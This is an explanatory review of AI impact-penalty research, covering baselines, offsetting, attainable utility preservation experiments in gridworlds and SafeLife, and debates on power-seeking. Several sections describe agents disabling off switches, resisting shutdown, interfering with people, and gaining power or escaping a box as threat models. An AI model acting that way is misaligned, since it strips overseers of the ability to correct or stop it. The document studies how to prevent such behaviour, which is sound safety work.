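This reflects a disagreement about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues say it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent doesn't cause those outcomes, so they aren't its side effects. Their view works for the sushi belt, because if the baseline were an ideal world in which nobody ate the last dish, the agent would again take food from people. It doesn't work for the car, because once a person has handed over the wheel, the agent has, in any ordinary sense, caused a crash that follows from its inaction.

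The right baseline depends on whether the agent has taken charge of something that fails without it. A moving car crashes if its driver does nothing, so a designer who uses the same no-op baseline for a cleaning robot and a car lets the car do any amount of damage up to the level of a crash without penalty, perhaps without noticing. Someone could also do this deliberately. For example, an operator could declare a leaking chemical plant to be the default so that the measure doesn't penalize the leak.

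### Unstable systems and chance events

Lindner and colleagues consider environments so sensitive to small disturbances that every action, even a step across the room, leads to a very different future. Everything the agent does then has a large measured impact under both kinds of inaction baseline. The agent does nothing if λ is high, and if λ is low enough to let it work, the penalty no longer distinguishes real damage from the large changes that any action causes.

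An impact measure can be highly sensitive to typical actions, such as moving, or to atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. High sensitivity to atypical actions does little harm, because deterring them hardly affects the agent's normal work, but high sensitivity to typical actions stops the agent from working at all. Better forecasting makes this problem worse, because an agent with a powerful physics model can predict more of the distant consequences of each action. Giving the agent a poorer model would be unwise, since it needs a good one to avoid side effects. Describing the world more coarsely helps only partly, because a change in the weather is still visible in coarse features.

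Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of single futures. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They don't want to count this as high impact, because any number of small events could have swung the result and nobody could have predicted it. They count the AI's impact as low if its presence leaves the probability of each outcome almost unchanged. Lindner and colleagues recommended the same approach in 2021 but knew of no method that had put it into practice.

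Krakovna and colleagues argue the opposite. In their example, an agent stands idle in a room with a vase, and there is a 10% chance that a person will come in and knock the vase over. They want the agent not to interfere when this happens, and not to break the vase itself in the other 90% of cases. If the baseline is an average, the vase has a 0.9 chance of being whole in it. An agent that stands by while the person breaks the vase is then penalized for a loss of 0.9, so it has a reason to get in the person's way.

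Comparing overall probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein suggest, avoids this incentive. An agent that always stands by matches the baseline, because the vase survives with probability 0.9 in both cases. But so does an agent that always saves the vase from the visitor and then breaks it on one day in ten. Krakovna and colleagues therefore want to compare the outcome with what would have happened in the specific world the agent is in, where the visitor either was or was not going to come. In a simulation, the designer can do this by fixing the random seed, the number that determines all chance events, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do it outside a simulation. No baseline both makes the penalty robust to chaos, as averaging does, and prevents interference, as fixing the chance events does.

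A person's own expectations of what the agent would do could also serve as the baseline. This comes close to what people mean when they say that something had a big impact on them, and it would rule out the crash, since nobody expects a driver to let go of the wheel. But the agent would still have to model an imagined world, and it would need a great deal of information from the person, whose expectations may be vague or contradictory. Lindner and colleagues more modestly propose that the agent treat a high impact score as a signal to ask the designer for feedback.

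### When undoing an action is the right thing to do

Krakovna and colleagues concluded from their belt experiments that the stepwise inaction baseline was the best of the three. Their 2020 paper reversed this judgement with an example in which people want the agent to offset an effect of its action. An agent has to open the front door of a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

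With the stepwise inaction baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the door stays open in the rollout. It receives this penalty whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Closing it takes an extra step, and if the penalty counts gains as well as losses, the agent is also penalized for saving the vase. The inaction baseline always compares the agent's situation with a world in which the door is shut and the vase is whole. The agent therefore has a reason to close the door, because doing so returns it to that world.

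Lindner and colleagues generalise from the two vases. Offsetting is undesirable when it reverses a consequence of completing the task, such as a rescued vase, but desirable when it reverses something the agent did only on the way to completing it, such as opening a door. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting and the stepwise inaction baseline encourages neither, so they conclude that designers need a new baseline.

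Krakovna and colleagues would rather keep the inaction baseline and prevent the bad kind of offsetting through the task reward. The agent would receive a reward r at every step in which the vase is whole, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt. In the earlier calculation, the agent then gains r and loses p at each step after the rescue, so it keeps the vase whole if r is greater than p. The penalty can now be set to a strength that produces the desired behaviour, which was not possible with the single reward.

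Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this. First, states in which the task is complete can have harmful side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore them. Second, many tasks have no finished state and give reward gradually. Third, an agent rewarded for as long as the vase is whole has a reason to avoid being switched off. Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, added that the benefits of a task can be too many to list. For example, a cure for cancer matters because of everything people do with the extra years. Krakovna agreed that specifying all this would be difficult.

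Lindner and colleagues instead propose drawing a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent could offset any of its effects except those the graph shows as direct effects of reaching the goal. In the belt world, an arrow runs from "vase off the belt" to "vase whole", so the agent must leave the vase whole. In the shop example, no arrow runs from "agent at the shop" to "door open", so the agent may close the door.

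This works for both examples, but it fails in a case that Krakovna and Filan discussed, where an agent builds a nuclear power station that pollutes. People want the agent to clean up the pollution and leave the electricity supply alone, but both are effects of the finished station. A rule that protects everything downstream of the goal would therefore protect the pollution too. To tell the two apart, the agent needs to know which effects people wanted, and a causal graph doesn't contain that information.

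Naiff and Goel suggest that the time elapsed may be a rough guide to whether undoing an effect is harmful. Undoing a temporary disturbance soon afterwards is usually harmless or helpful, but undoing something from long ago can be very harmful because other people may have made decisions that rely on it. They consider an agent that chooses its actions for a limited window and compares them with doing nothing over the same window. This agent would close the door on its way out but would have no reason to reverse last year's work. It could still offset the effects of its task within the window, and it would miss damage that appears after the window ends.

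### Rewarding only the future tasks that inaction would allow

The same 2020 paper derives its reward for keeping future tasks achievable from a reason for caring about side effects, namely that people may want to do other things in the same place afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues model this as a current task followed by one unknown future task, which starts from whatever state the agent leaves behind. A broken vase matters because nobody can put flowers in it later. At each time step, the agent receives

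extra reward = λ · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the future task is to reach goal state i, and in the paper every state is equally likely to be the goal. Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of goal state i from s, E[γᴺ]. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ if it hasn't, because the paper treats 1 − γ as the chance that the task stops at any given step. Here λ weights a reward instead of a penalty.

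On its own, this reward leads to interference. Suppose the world has two states, "sushi on the belt" and "sushi eaten", and the first turns into the second unless the agent prevents it. Holding the sushi back keeps both future tasks possible, while letting it be eaten leaves only one. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the agent will hold the sushi back unless the future task that needs it eaten is far more likely than the one that needs it whole. At a γ of 0.99, it would have to be at least 100 times as likely.

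This example led them to a formal definition of interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy would earn more than the baseline policy when the task reward is removed and only the extra reward remains. In other words, an agent with no task should do nothing.

To meet this condition, they add an imaginary reference agent, which has followed the baseline policy since the start. Both agents set out for the same future goal, and whichever arrives first has to wait for the other. If the real agent needs N steps and the reference agent needs N′, the value of the future task becomes

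Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(N, N′)]

Suppose the reference agent can put flowers in the vase in 4 steps. If the real agent has moved the vase and needs 10 steps, its value drops from γ⁴ to γ¹⁰. If the real agent needs only 2, its value is still γ⁴, because it has to wait for the reference agent. The reference agent can't complete any task that involves the sushi, because in the baseline someone has eaten it. The value of those tasks is 0 whatever the real agent does, so it gets no reward for saving the sushi.

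This removes interference in a world without chance events. The larger of N and N′ can't be smaller than N′, so no policy can earn more than the reference agent would earn by itself, and an agent that follows the baseline policy earns exactly that amount. This proof doesn't carry over to worlds with chance events, because of cases like the clumsy visitor.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method on a version of the Sushi world in which interfering takes the agent on a longer route. When calculated exactly, the future-task reward led to 1 interference per episode without the baseline and 0 with it. With the neural-network approximation, the figures were 0.64 and 0.05. The baseline did not change the number of side effects in the other worlds, which is unsurprising, since nothing moves there unless the agent moves it. They set λ to the highest value at which the agent still earned its full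 task reward, or at least 90% of it for the approximation. A designer could do the same, because this method does not require the hidden score.

The NeurIPS reviewers of Krakovna and colleagues' paper were initially concerned that its evidence was limited to gridworlds with simple rewards and no chance events, but they agreed to accept it after the authors replied and proposed changes. The experiment provides even narrower evidence about the baseline, because Sushi was the only one of its gridworlds in which anything happened that the agent didn't cause.

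The reference agent also depends on the episode having a clear beginning. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna was dissatisfied with this part of her proposal. If an agent works continuously, the inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had been absent the whole time, which becomes less and less relevant to the agent's actual situation. The designer could restart the comparison whenever the agent finishes part of its work, but she found that ad hoc. She thought it possible that no elegant baseline exists and that designers will have to settle for one that is "not too bad in practice".

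## Attainable utility preservation: the method and its tests

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) combines the stepwise inaction baseline with the attainable-utility difference. At every step, the agent compares how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals after its chosen action and after a no-op, and it loses reward if the two differ. Alexander Turner first described the method in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a 2018 forum post. He and his co-authors then tested simpler versions in small gridworlds (2019) and in SafeLife, a much larger game world (2020).

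### The AUP reward

In the gridworld paper, Turner and colleagues define the penalty for taking action a in state s as

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here ∅ is the no-op, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn for auxiliary reward i if it took action a first. The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. To remove the units, they divide by the total that the agent could earn for all the auxiliary rewards after a no-op:

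scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent then learns from the AUP reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

In an invented example with two auxiliary rewards, the agent could earn 100 for the first and 150 for the second after a no-op. After pushing a crate into a corner, it could earn 80 and 155. The changes of 20 and 5 add up to a penalty of 25, which is divided by a scale of 250 to give 0.1. With λ at 0.67, the push reduces the agent's reward by 0.067.

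Doubling every auxiliary reward doubles both the penalty and the scale, so the scaled penalty for the push stays the same. But in a task that never ends, adding 1 to each auxiliary reward at every step would leave the differences unchanged and increase the scale, which would reduce the scaled penalty. The designer can avoid this by using the penalty for some mild action as the scale.

The 2018 version measured impact in units set by a reference action. Turner imagined a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal. The penalty for sending the signal is one unit, and the designer gives the agent a budget of these units. An agent could gain by making the reference action more disruptive, because its other actions would then count as fewer units. Turner therefore added a penalty for any action that the agent expects to enlarge the unit. The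 2018 version also took every computable utility function as an auxiliary goal, which no real system could calculate. The 2019 version needs only a finite list of auxiliary rewards from the designer.

### How the agent learns

At first the agent knows none of the Q-values. The simplest AUP agent learns them by Q-learning, which keeps a table with one estimate for each action in each state. This agent has one table per auxiliary reward and another for the AUP reward. Suppose action a has just taken the agent from state s to state s′.

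1. For each auxiliary reward, the agent computes a target, which is the auxiliary reward for this step plus γ times the highest Qᵢ available in s′.
2. It moves its old estimate of Qᵢ(s, a) towards the target by a fraction α of the gap.
3. From these tables, it computes the penalty and the scale, and from them the AUP reward for this step.
4. It updates the AUP table in the same way, with the AUP reward in place of the auxiliary reward.

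Turner and colleagues prove that all the tables converge under the usual conditions for Q-learning. The auxiliary tables converge first, which fixes the penalty and the scale. The rest is ordinary Q-learning with a fixed reward.

In the experiments, the agent moved at random for 4,000 episodes while it filled in its tables. For the next 2,000 episodes, it moved at random a fifth of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest AUP value. Turner and colleagues call this agent "model-free" because it has no model of the world and compares its action with a single no-op. The full AUP agent uses the same learned auxiliary values but has a perfect model. It plans nine steps ahead and compares inaction rollouts that run to the ninth step.

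### Why finishing the task is worth 1 − λ

In the gridworlds with a goal square, reaching the square earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can't collect any auxiliary reward after that, so Qᵢ is 0 for every auxiliary reward. The penalty for the final step is therefore the sum of |0 − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, which equals the scale. Since the ratio of penalty to scale is 1, the agent's reward for finishing is 1 − λ, regardless of the auxiliary rewards or the size of the world.

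Finishing is worth 0.33 at a λ of 0.67, but its value is negative at any λ above 1. The agent then never steps onto the goal square, because no-ops carry no penalty.

Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer can apparently start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. Armstrong and Levinstein had judged that procedure unsafe for a powerful AI. The gridworlds can't settle the disagreement, partly because the ceiling at 1 exists only where finishing the task also ends the agent's existence. An agent that carries on afterwards can still pursue its auxiliary goals, so the penalty for finishing depends only on how much the last action changes its ability to achieve them.

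### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, some of which they adapted from earlier work. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and each episode lasts at most 20 steps.

| World | The side effect |
|---|---|
| Options | The agent pushes a crate into a corner on its way to the goal |
| Damage | The agent bumps into a person who is pacing across its path |
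| Correction | The agent disables an off switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps |
| Offset | The agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back |
| Interference | The agent blocks a pallet that is moving towards a person |

The task reward was 1 in each world, and a hidden score deducted 2 for the side effect. For every trial, the researchers drew 30 new auxiliary rewards, each assigning every state a random value between 0 and 1. The discount factor was 0.996 and λ was 0.67. The auxiliary rewards contained no information about crates, people or vases, and why preserving random goals should protect human ones is a separate question.

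The experiments compared AUP with ordinary Q-learning, relative reachability, and four versions of AUP that each changed one design choice. A "yes" means the agent achieved the best possible outcome.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, one-step comparison (model-free) | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
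| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Most of the failures match the incentives described in the previous section. The agent with the starting-state baseline took a detour to stop the pallet, and the agent with the inaction baseline returned the vase to the belt. The agent without a penalty passed Offset and Interference because it had no penalty to reduce.

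Turner and colleagues attribute the failures of relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues' measure, to the inaction baseline and losses-only penalty they gave that agent. The corresponding versions of AUP failed the same tests. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well. The table therefore supports those two choices, but it doesn't show that attainable utility is a better measure than reachability.

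Each world has one fixed layout and one side effect, which the designers knew in advance. In these worlds, the model-free agent needed surprisingly few auxiliary rewards, and five were enough even in Options. It was more sensitive to the discount factor γ than to the number of auxiliary rewards. If γ is low, the auxiliary values depend heavily on what is next to the agent, so every step changes them and lowers the agent's reward. Performance in Options was best when γ was about 0.996 and fell as γ approached 1, because the agent then needed more experience to learn the values. When λ was too small, the agent went back to pushing the crate into the corner.

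Learning errors can also look like a fault in the penalty. An early draft of the paper reported that the AUP agent stopped a person from eating sushi at one setting and succeeded in only 14 of 20 runs of the crate puzzle. In *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, the post that announced the paper, Turner suspected that the learning process caused the sushi result, because planning agents with the same learned values behaved well. He also expected the crate result to improve. He later added that he had been right and updated the paper. A deployed system would have to learn its auxiliary values too, so it could make such errors even with a sound penalty.

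The 2018 post describes one odd behavior that the penalty did cause. In a world where the agent had to cross a dog's path without running the dog over, the agent waited until near the end of its plan to cross. The rollouts assume that the agent stops acting after each step, and an agent that stopped in the dog's path would do harm. According to Turner, AUP agents avoid any plan in which stopping partway would have a large impact, even if the completed plan would be harmless. Lindner and colleagues' robot that never jumps is a more extreme case.

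### The off switch

In Correction, the agent can't reach the goal unless it disables the switch, so the best outcome is for it to give up the task and let the episode end. This was the hardest of the five tests, and only two of the seven agents passed it.

A calculation by Turner and colleagues shows why a one-step comparison fails. It uses a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every step during which the agent is switched on. At a γ of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250, because the agent then stays on forever. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step, so it loses almost nothing by waiting. Turner and colleagues put the value of waiting at γ/(1 − γ) = 249, which makes the penalty 1. (The agent is still on while it waits, so if that step is also rewarded, both values are 250 and the penalty is zero.) After being divided by the scale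 and multiplied by λ, a penalty of 1 reduces the agent's reward by about 0.003. The agent disables the switch because the reward for finishing is much larger, at 0.33.

The penalty should compare disabling the switch with doing nothing until the agent is off. An agent that is off has an attainable utility of 0, so the penalty for disabling the switch is 250. Inaction rollouts make this comparison by following one agent that disables the switch and then waits, and another that only waits. The ratio of penalty to scale is now 250/249, so disabling the switch reduces the agent's reward by about 0.67. That is more than the 0.33 it gets for finishing, so the agent does better by accepting the shutdown.

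By the same arithmetic, the agent is penalized λ for disabling the switch and another λ for finishing, which leaves it with 1 − 2λ. With this auxiliary reward, rollouts would therefore protect the switch only if λ were above about 0.5. A designer who lowered λ to get more work out of the agent could go below that threshold without seeing any change in worlds that have no off switch.

A losses-only penalty ignores the gain from staying on, so no value of λ would protect the switch.

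Turner pointed out in 2018 that counting both increases and decreases also penalizes an agent for switching itself off when it expects to stay on, and for preventing a shutdown when it expects one. If an agent thinks a shutdown is unlikely and then sees a person reach for the switch, it updates its forecast, and the new default is a world in which it is off. Resisting the shutdown then carries the full penalty.

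The two research groups disagree about the starting-state baseline. In Turner and colleagues' test, the agent with this baseline disabled the switch unless λ was above 1. They give the same reason as for the one-step comparison. At the start, the agent still has time to disable the switch and pursue any goal, so its attainable utilities are already high. Disabling the switch keeps them high, and only a shutdown would reduce them to zero.

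Krakovna and colleagues used the same world, and their agent left the switch alone under every penalty with the starting-state baseline. They suggest this is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. An agent that has disabled it can never return to a state in which the switch works, so a comparison with the starting state produces a penalty.

The difference in how the groups set λ may matter more. Turner and colleagues used 0.67 throughout, while Krakovna and colleagues again chose whichever of their eight values gave the best hidden score. In this world an agent gets the best hidden score by abandoning its task, so choosing λ by that score favours any value high enough to make the task not worth doing. That fits Turner and colleagues' observation about values above 1, although the two papers' values aren't comparable because their formulas scale the penalty differently. Neither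 paper tests this explanation. If it is right, the agents in Krakovna and colleagues' test left the switch alone because the penalty made the task not worth doing, and a weaker penalty might have changed the result.

But the losses-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility failed with the inaction baseline even at the best of the eight values, so tuning can't explain those failures. Unreachability passed with that baseline. Krakovna and colleagues had no results for the stepwise baseline because their method of computing rollouts didn't work in this world.

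They also warn that their result doesn't carry over to an older off-switch test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode. Whether an impact penalty protects an off switch therefore depends partly on how the designer represents being off.

### SafeLife

The gridworlds have a few dozen states each, so an agent can learn a value for every one. SafeLife, which Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced in 2019, has billions of states. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid where each cell is alive or dead and a fixed rule updates it based on how many of its neighbours are alive. Small disturbances can spread and turn a stable pattern into chaos. In SafeLife, an agent walks through the grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. No cell comes to life or dies in the eight squares around the agent, so the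 agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by coming close.

Turner and colleagues used four tasks in their 2020 study. In the three "append" tasks, the agent earns reward for grey cells on blue squares. One is an easy version, one has more green cells, and one has generators that produce yellow cells at random. In the "prune" task, the agent earns reward for removing red cells. The task reward ignores the green patterns, so a separate side-effect score measures how far the agent has disturbed them. It compares the green cells at the end of the episode with where they would have been without the agent. This is an inaction baseline, although the penalty used to train the agents had a stepwise one. A score of zero is perfect, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4.

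A reward with a separate random value for each state would take far too long to learn in such a large world, so the researchers had a neural network produce the auxiliary reward. For the first 100,000 steps, the agent acted at random and collected images of the grid. The researchers used these images to train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. They had it compress each image to one number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward, without choosing what it should represent.

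For the next million steps, a second network learned the Q-values for this auxiliary reward. The agent then trained on the AUP reward for the remaining 3.9 million steps, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. If λ is too high before the agent has learned the task, the agent avoids the penalty by doing nothing.

Unlike the formula in the gridworld paper, the SafeLife formula divides the penalty by the number of auxiliary rewards and has no scale term. Finishing is therefore no longer worth 1 − λ, and a λ of 0.1 in SafeLife can't be compared with 0.67 in the gridworlds. The SafeLife agent also had no model and no rollouts. It compared its action with a single no-op, like the version of AUP that disabled the off switch in Correction. SafeLife has no off switch, so the study doesn't show whether a larger agent would disable one.

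The main comparison was with PPO, a standard training algorithm, which also trained the AUP agent. The baseline agent received only the task reward.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Append, easy | higher | 27.8% |
| Append, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Append, with generators | 111% | 39% |
| Prune | about the same | about 75% |

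The results are averages over several sets of eight random levels, with up to five runs on each set. The results for the second task were measured after six million steps because the agents needed longer to learn it.

A much simpler "naive" penalty, which counts roughly how many cells differ from the starting state, often led to fewer side effects than AUP. The agent with this penalty disturbed fewer green cells than the AUP agent in the prune task and in the append task with more green cells, and both did well in the easy append task. The naive-penalty agent earned less reward in all three. These worlds are static until the agent acts, so the naive penalty measured almost the same thing as the side-effect score. In the task with generators, where the grid changes by itself, the agent with the naive penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. The starting-state baseline fails here as it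 did in the gridworlds.

Turner and colleagues attribute AUP's higher reward to its tolerance of changes that the agent can undo. They prove that if the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, its attainable utility for any reward between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). The maximum attainable utility is 1/(1 − γ). With the γ of 0.97 used in SafeLife, a change that takes one step to reverse can therefore alter attainable utility by at most 3% of the maximum, and one that takes ten steps by at most 26%. This bound does not apply to irreversible changes. An AUP agent can push a crate aside with little penalty, while the naive penalty is the same for every changed cell.

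They also tried an auxiliary reward without the autoencoder, using a random weighted sum over a shrunken image. This version matched plain PPO on the prune task and did slightly worse than AUP on the append task with more green cells. In the task with generators, it cut side effects by 48% and earned as much as AUP, although the paper also lists it among the methods that did extremely poorly there. The autoencoder seems to help, but the paper doesn't establish what it contributes.

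Further runs on the easy append task varied one or two settings at a time. Even at its worst setting, AUP caused fewer side effects than PPO, whatever the number of training levels. In the gridworlds, adding auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects without hurting task performance. In SafeLife, one auxiliary reward worked well, but the results with four or eight surprised the researchers, who ask in their conclusion why more than two perform poorly. A λ of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

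The size of the benefit is uncertain too. In these runs, AUP with its default settings caused just over half of PPO's side effects, compared with 27.8% in the first comparison on the same task. Turner and colleagues' own data suggest that performance depends on which random levels the agent gets. They mostly tested agents on the levels used for training. When every episode took place on a new level, AUP still reduced side effects noticeably without reducing reward if its autoencoder used 16 numbers instead of one.

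AUP's higher reward on two tasks also needs explaining, since a penalty should make a task harder. Turner and colleagues noticed that the agent learned faster than PPO once the penalty was in place, and they suspect that the penalty happened to guide it towards useful behaviour early in training. If so, part of the gain in reward is unrelated to impact. They also note that AUP affects only the behaviour the agent eventually learns, so the agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

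### After SafeLife

Both studies are small by the standards of later AI research. A SafeLife run with AUP took about eight hours on one graphics processor, and the agent's network had three hidden layers. The researchers left SafeLife's harder pruning levels, its navigation tasks, and environments without a no-op action for future work. A code repository called *Auxiliary Utility Preservation* adapts both papers to Procgen, OpenAI's set of randomly generated video games, which would test the method in less abstract settings.

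In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a 2020 post about both studies, Turner was optimistic that the method would basically solve side effects for AI below human level. He narrowed this forecast in June 2021. He still expected the method to solve a significant part of the problem when one agent works for one person, but he expected trouble when an agent doesn't act physically on nearby objects. If a robot breaks a vase beside it, it can no longer use the vase in various ways, so its auxiliary values change. Damage on the other side of the world may leave those values unchanged, even if it seriously harms people there. When an agent sends emails or runs code on distant servers, most of its effects are out of its own reach, which is one reason to consider having a language model score the impact instead.

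## Can a penalty that ignores human values protect them?

In the gridworlds, the full AUP agent avoided every side effect even though its auxiliary rewards were random. Turner argues that attainable utilities for different goals mostly rise and fall together, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals also preserves its ability to pursue the right one. He adds that an AI with a badly chosen goal causes a catastrophe by gaining power, because power helps with almost any goal. If so, a penalty on gaining power removes the reason for the catastrophe without requiring the designer to describe human values.

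### Goals that rise and fall together

Turner gives the example of a meteor strike, after which humans, trout and AIs can no longer survive or look at blue things. He calls this an objective catastrophe, an event that destroys many agents' ability to get what they want, whatever that is. By contrast, gaining money or energy helps with most goals.

In 2021, Turner and four co-authors published theorems that support part of this claim. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates their definition of power:

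power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V_R(s) − R(s)]

V_R(s) is the agent's attainable utility in state s for a reward function R, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that a state offering more options has at least as much power under most reward functions. "Most" here means most of the ways to assign the same rewards to different states. Suppose an agent can accept being switched off, or enter a room and settle in either of two states there. There are six ways to distribute rewards of 1, 2 and 3 over these three states. The off state gets the 3 in two of them and a state in the room gets it in the other four, so an agent that cares about the long run enters the room in four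 of the six cases.

The theorem covers only the agent's own options, and other people's options can change in the opposite direction. Turner imagines someone who seizes another person's settlement and hires guards. The new occupant can achieve more of almost any goal, including the former owner's, since he could hand the land back, while the former owner can achieve less. AUP measures the change in the occupant's attainable utility, which has risen, so it penalises the seizure only because it counts gains as well as losses.

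Harm that affects only people is a harder case. If an agent releases a gas that poisons people but not machines, it may still be able to pursue random goals about as well as before, so its penalty may be small. Turner discusses a similar event that traumatises humans but leaves trout and AIs unaffected. He points out that the humans have lost power, because they can no longer build red cubes either. But an AUP agent calculates its penalty from its own power, not theirs. The argument that AUP protects people from this kind of harm therefore has to rest on the claim about catastrophes, which implies that the agent would have no reason to release the gas.

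Krakovna doubted that random goals measure anything people care about. She expected that in the real world, most of them would reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Turner replied that his real-world version scores the agent's observations instead of states of the world, and that the content of the goals hardly matters as long as power helps with all of them. He also asked about using the single auxiliary goal of staying switched on. Krakovna agreed that her objection didn't apply to that goal, which isn't random.

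Thorstad raises a related problem by replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the room has two, the highest of the twelve rewards falls in Dreamland ten times out of twelve. By the same reasoning used to predict that agents would avoid being switched off, most agents would now choose to count sheep forever. Thorstad concludes that either the threat is easy to fix, or a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as one, in which case we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states.

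The same problem affects a penalty based on random rewards. If each state gets a random reward between 0 and 1, as in the gridworlds, the best available reward averages 1/2 with one state, 2/3 with two and 10/11 with ten. An agent in Dreamland then counts as more powerful than one in the room, although it can do nothing to anyone. Random goals can replace a list of human values, but what the penalty measures still depends on how the designer divides the world into states.

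### Catastrophe by way of power

Turner's "catastrophic convergence conjecture" is that the optimal policies for goals not aligned with ours tend to be catastrophic because they gain power. He derives it from two claims. The first is that people who still control the future can usually make it go well, so a catastrophe requires that they lose control. The second is that, realistically, an AI would take control from them only to gain power for its own goal.

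He allows for exceptions. An AI whose goal is to harm people would be catastrophic even without a motive to seek power, and an AI that mismanages a power grid could trigger a nuclear war by accident. The conjecture also covers only a single AI, not harm that builds up from many systems acting at once.

The conjecture can be read as a strong claim, that most misaligned goals lead to catastrophe, or as a weaker one, that when misaligned goals do lead to catastrophe, the reason is power-seeking. The case for AUP depends only on the weaker claim, because a penalty on power would still prevent catastrophes caused by power-seeking even if few misaligned goals were dangerous.

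Thorstad mostly criticizes the strong reading. He separates three claims: that power would help an agent, that the agent will pursue it, and that the agent will pursue enough of it to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The 2021 theorems support a tendency to keep options open and avoid shutdown, but Turner and his co-authors only conjecture that optimal agents also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

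Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. He further objects that the theorems count reassignments of an agent's rewards, while an actual agent pursues the rewards it has. To predict its behaviour, we would need to know how its training selects among goals.

These arguments make a power penalty look less urgent, but they don't show that catastrophes would happen in some other way. No theorem or experiment supports the weak reading. Turner argues for it with familiar scenarios in which an AI becomes more able to achieve its goal, such as escaping its box, refusing to be shut down or covering the world in paperclips.

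### Penalising the gain

Turner asks what an ideal AUP agent would do if it were rewarded for making paperclips and penalized in proportion to how much its actions changed its power. Building many factories or copying itself would bring a large penalty, and doing nothing would produce no paperclips, so he expects the agent to make its existing production more efficient. Assuming the conjecture is true, he gives an 85% probability that the ideal version prevents catastrophe. The nearest experimental support comes from the off-switch gridworld, where the full AUP agent accepted shutdown.

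The actual AUP formula differs from this ideal because it adds up the absolute changes in attainable utility for each auxiliary goal. If an action raises one attainable utility by 5 and lowers another by 5, the average stays the same, but the agent still receives a penalty. The average can never change by more than the average of the absolute changes, so a small AUP penalty guarantees a small change in the agent's power, measured with the same goals against the same baseline. It guarantees nothing about power outside that comparison, for example if the agent builds a subagent. Turner did not think the formula fully captured the concept.

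An AUP agent also can't use power for good. For example, a designer couldn't have it stop another developer's dangerous AI, because that would take a great deal of power. Turner accepts this limit. He hopes for an agent that does useful work and that people can still switch off, not one that secures the future by itself.

### Starting strict and relaxing

Even with a good impact measure, the designer has to choose λ. Turner proved that this can be done safely if catastrophic plans have a much higher impact than useful ones.

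Give each plan a task utility between 0 and 1 and an impact score, scaled so that no useful plan scores above 1. Doing nothing has zero utility and zero impact. The agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

utility − λ · impact

Suppose every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least N. The plan's total is then at most 1 − λN. If λ is above 1/N, this is negative, so the agent would rather do nothing than carry out the plan.

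For the upper limit, suppose that a plan needs a utility of at least 0.4 to be useful and that the best useful plan has 0.7. Its total is at least 0.7 − λ. A plan that isn't good enough totals less than 0.4 however low its impact, so the agent picks something better once λ is below 0.3. With N = 10, any λ between 0.1 and 0.3 therefore makes the agent useful and keeps it from choosing a catastrophe. Here is an invented case with a useful plan of utility 0.7 and impact 1, and a catastrophic plan of utility 1 and impact 10:

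| λ | Do nothing | Useful plan | Catastrophic plan | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.3 | −9 | do nothing |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | useful plan |
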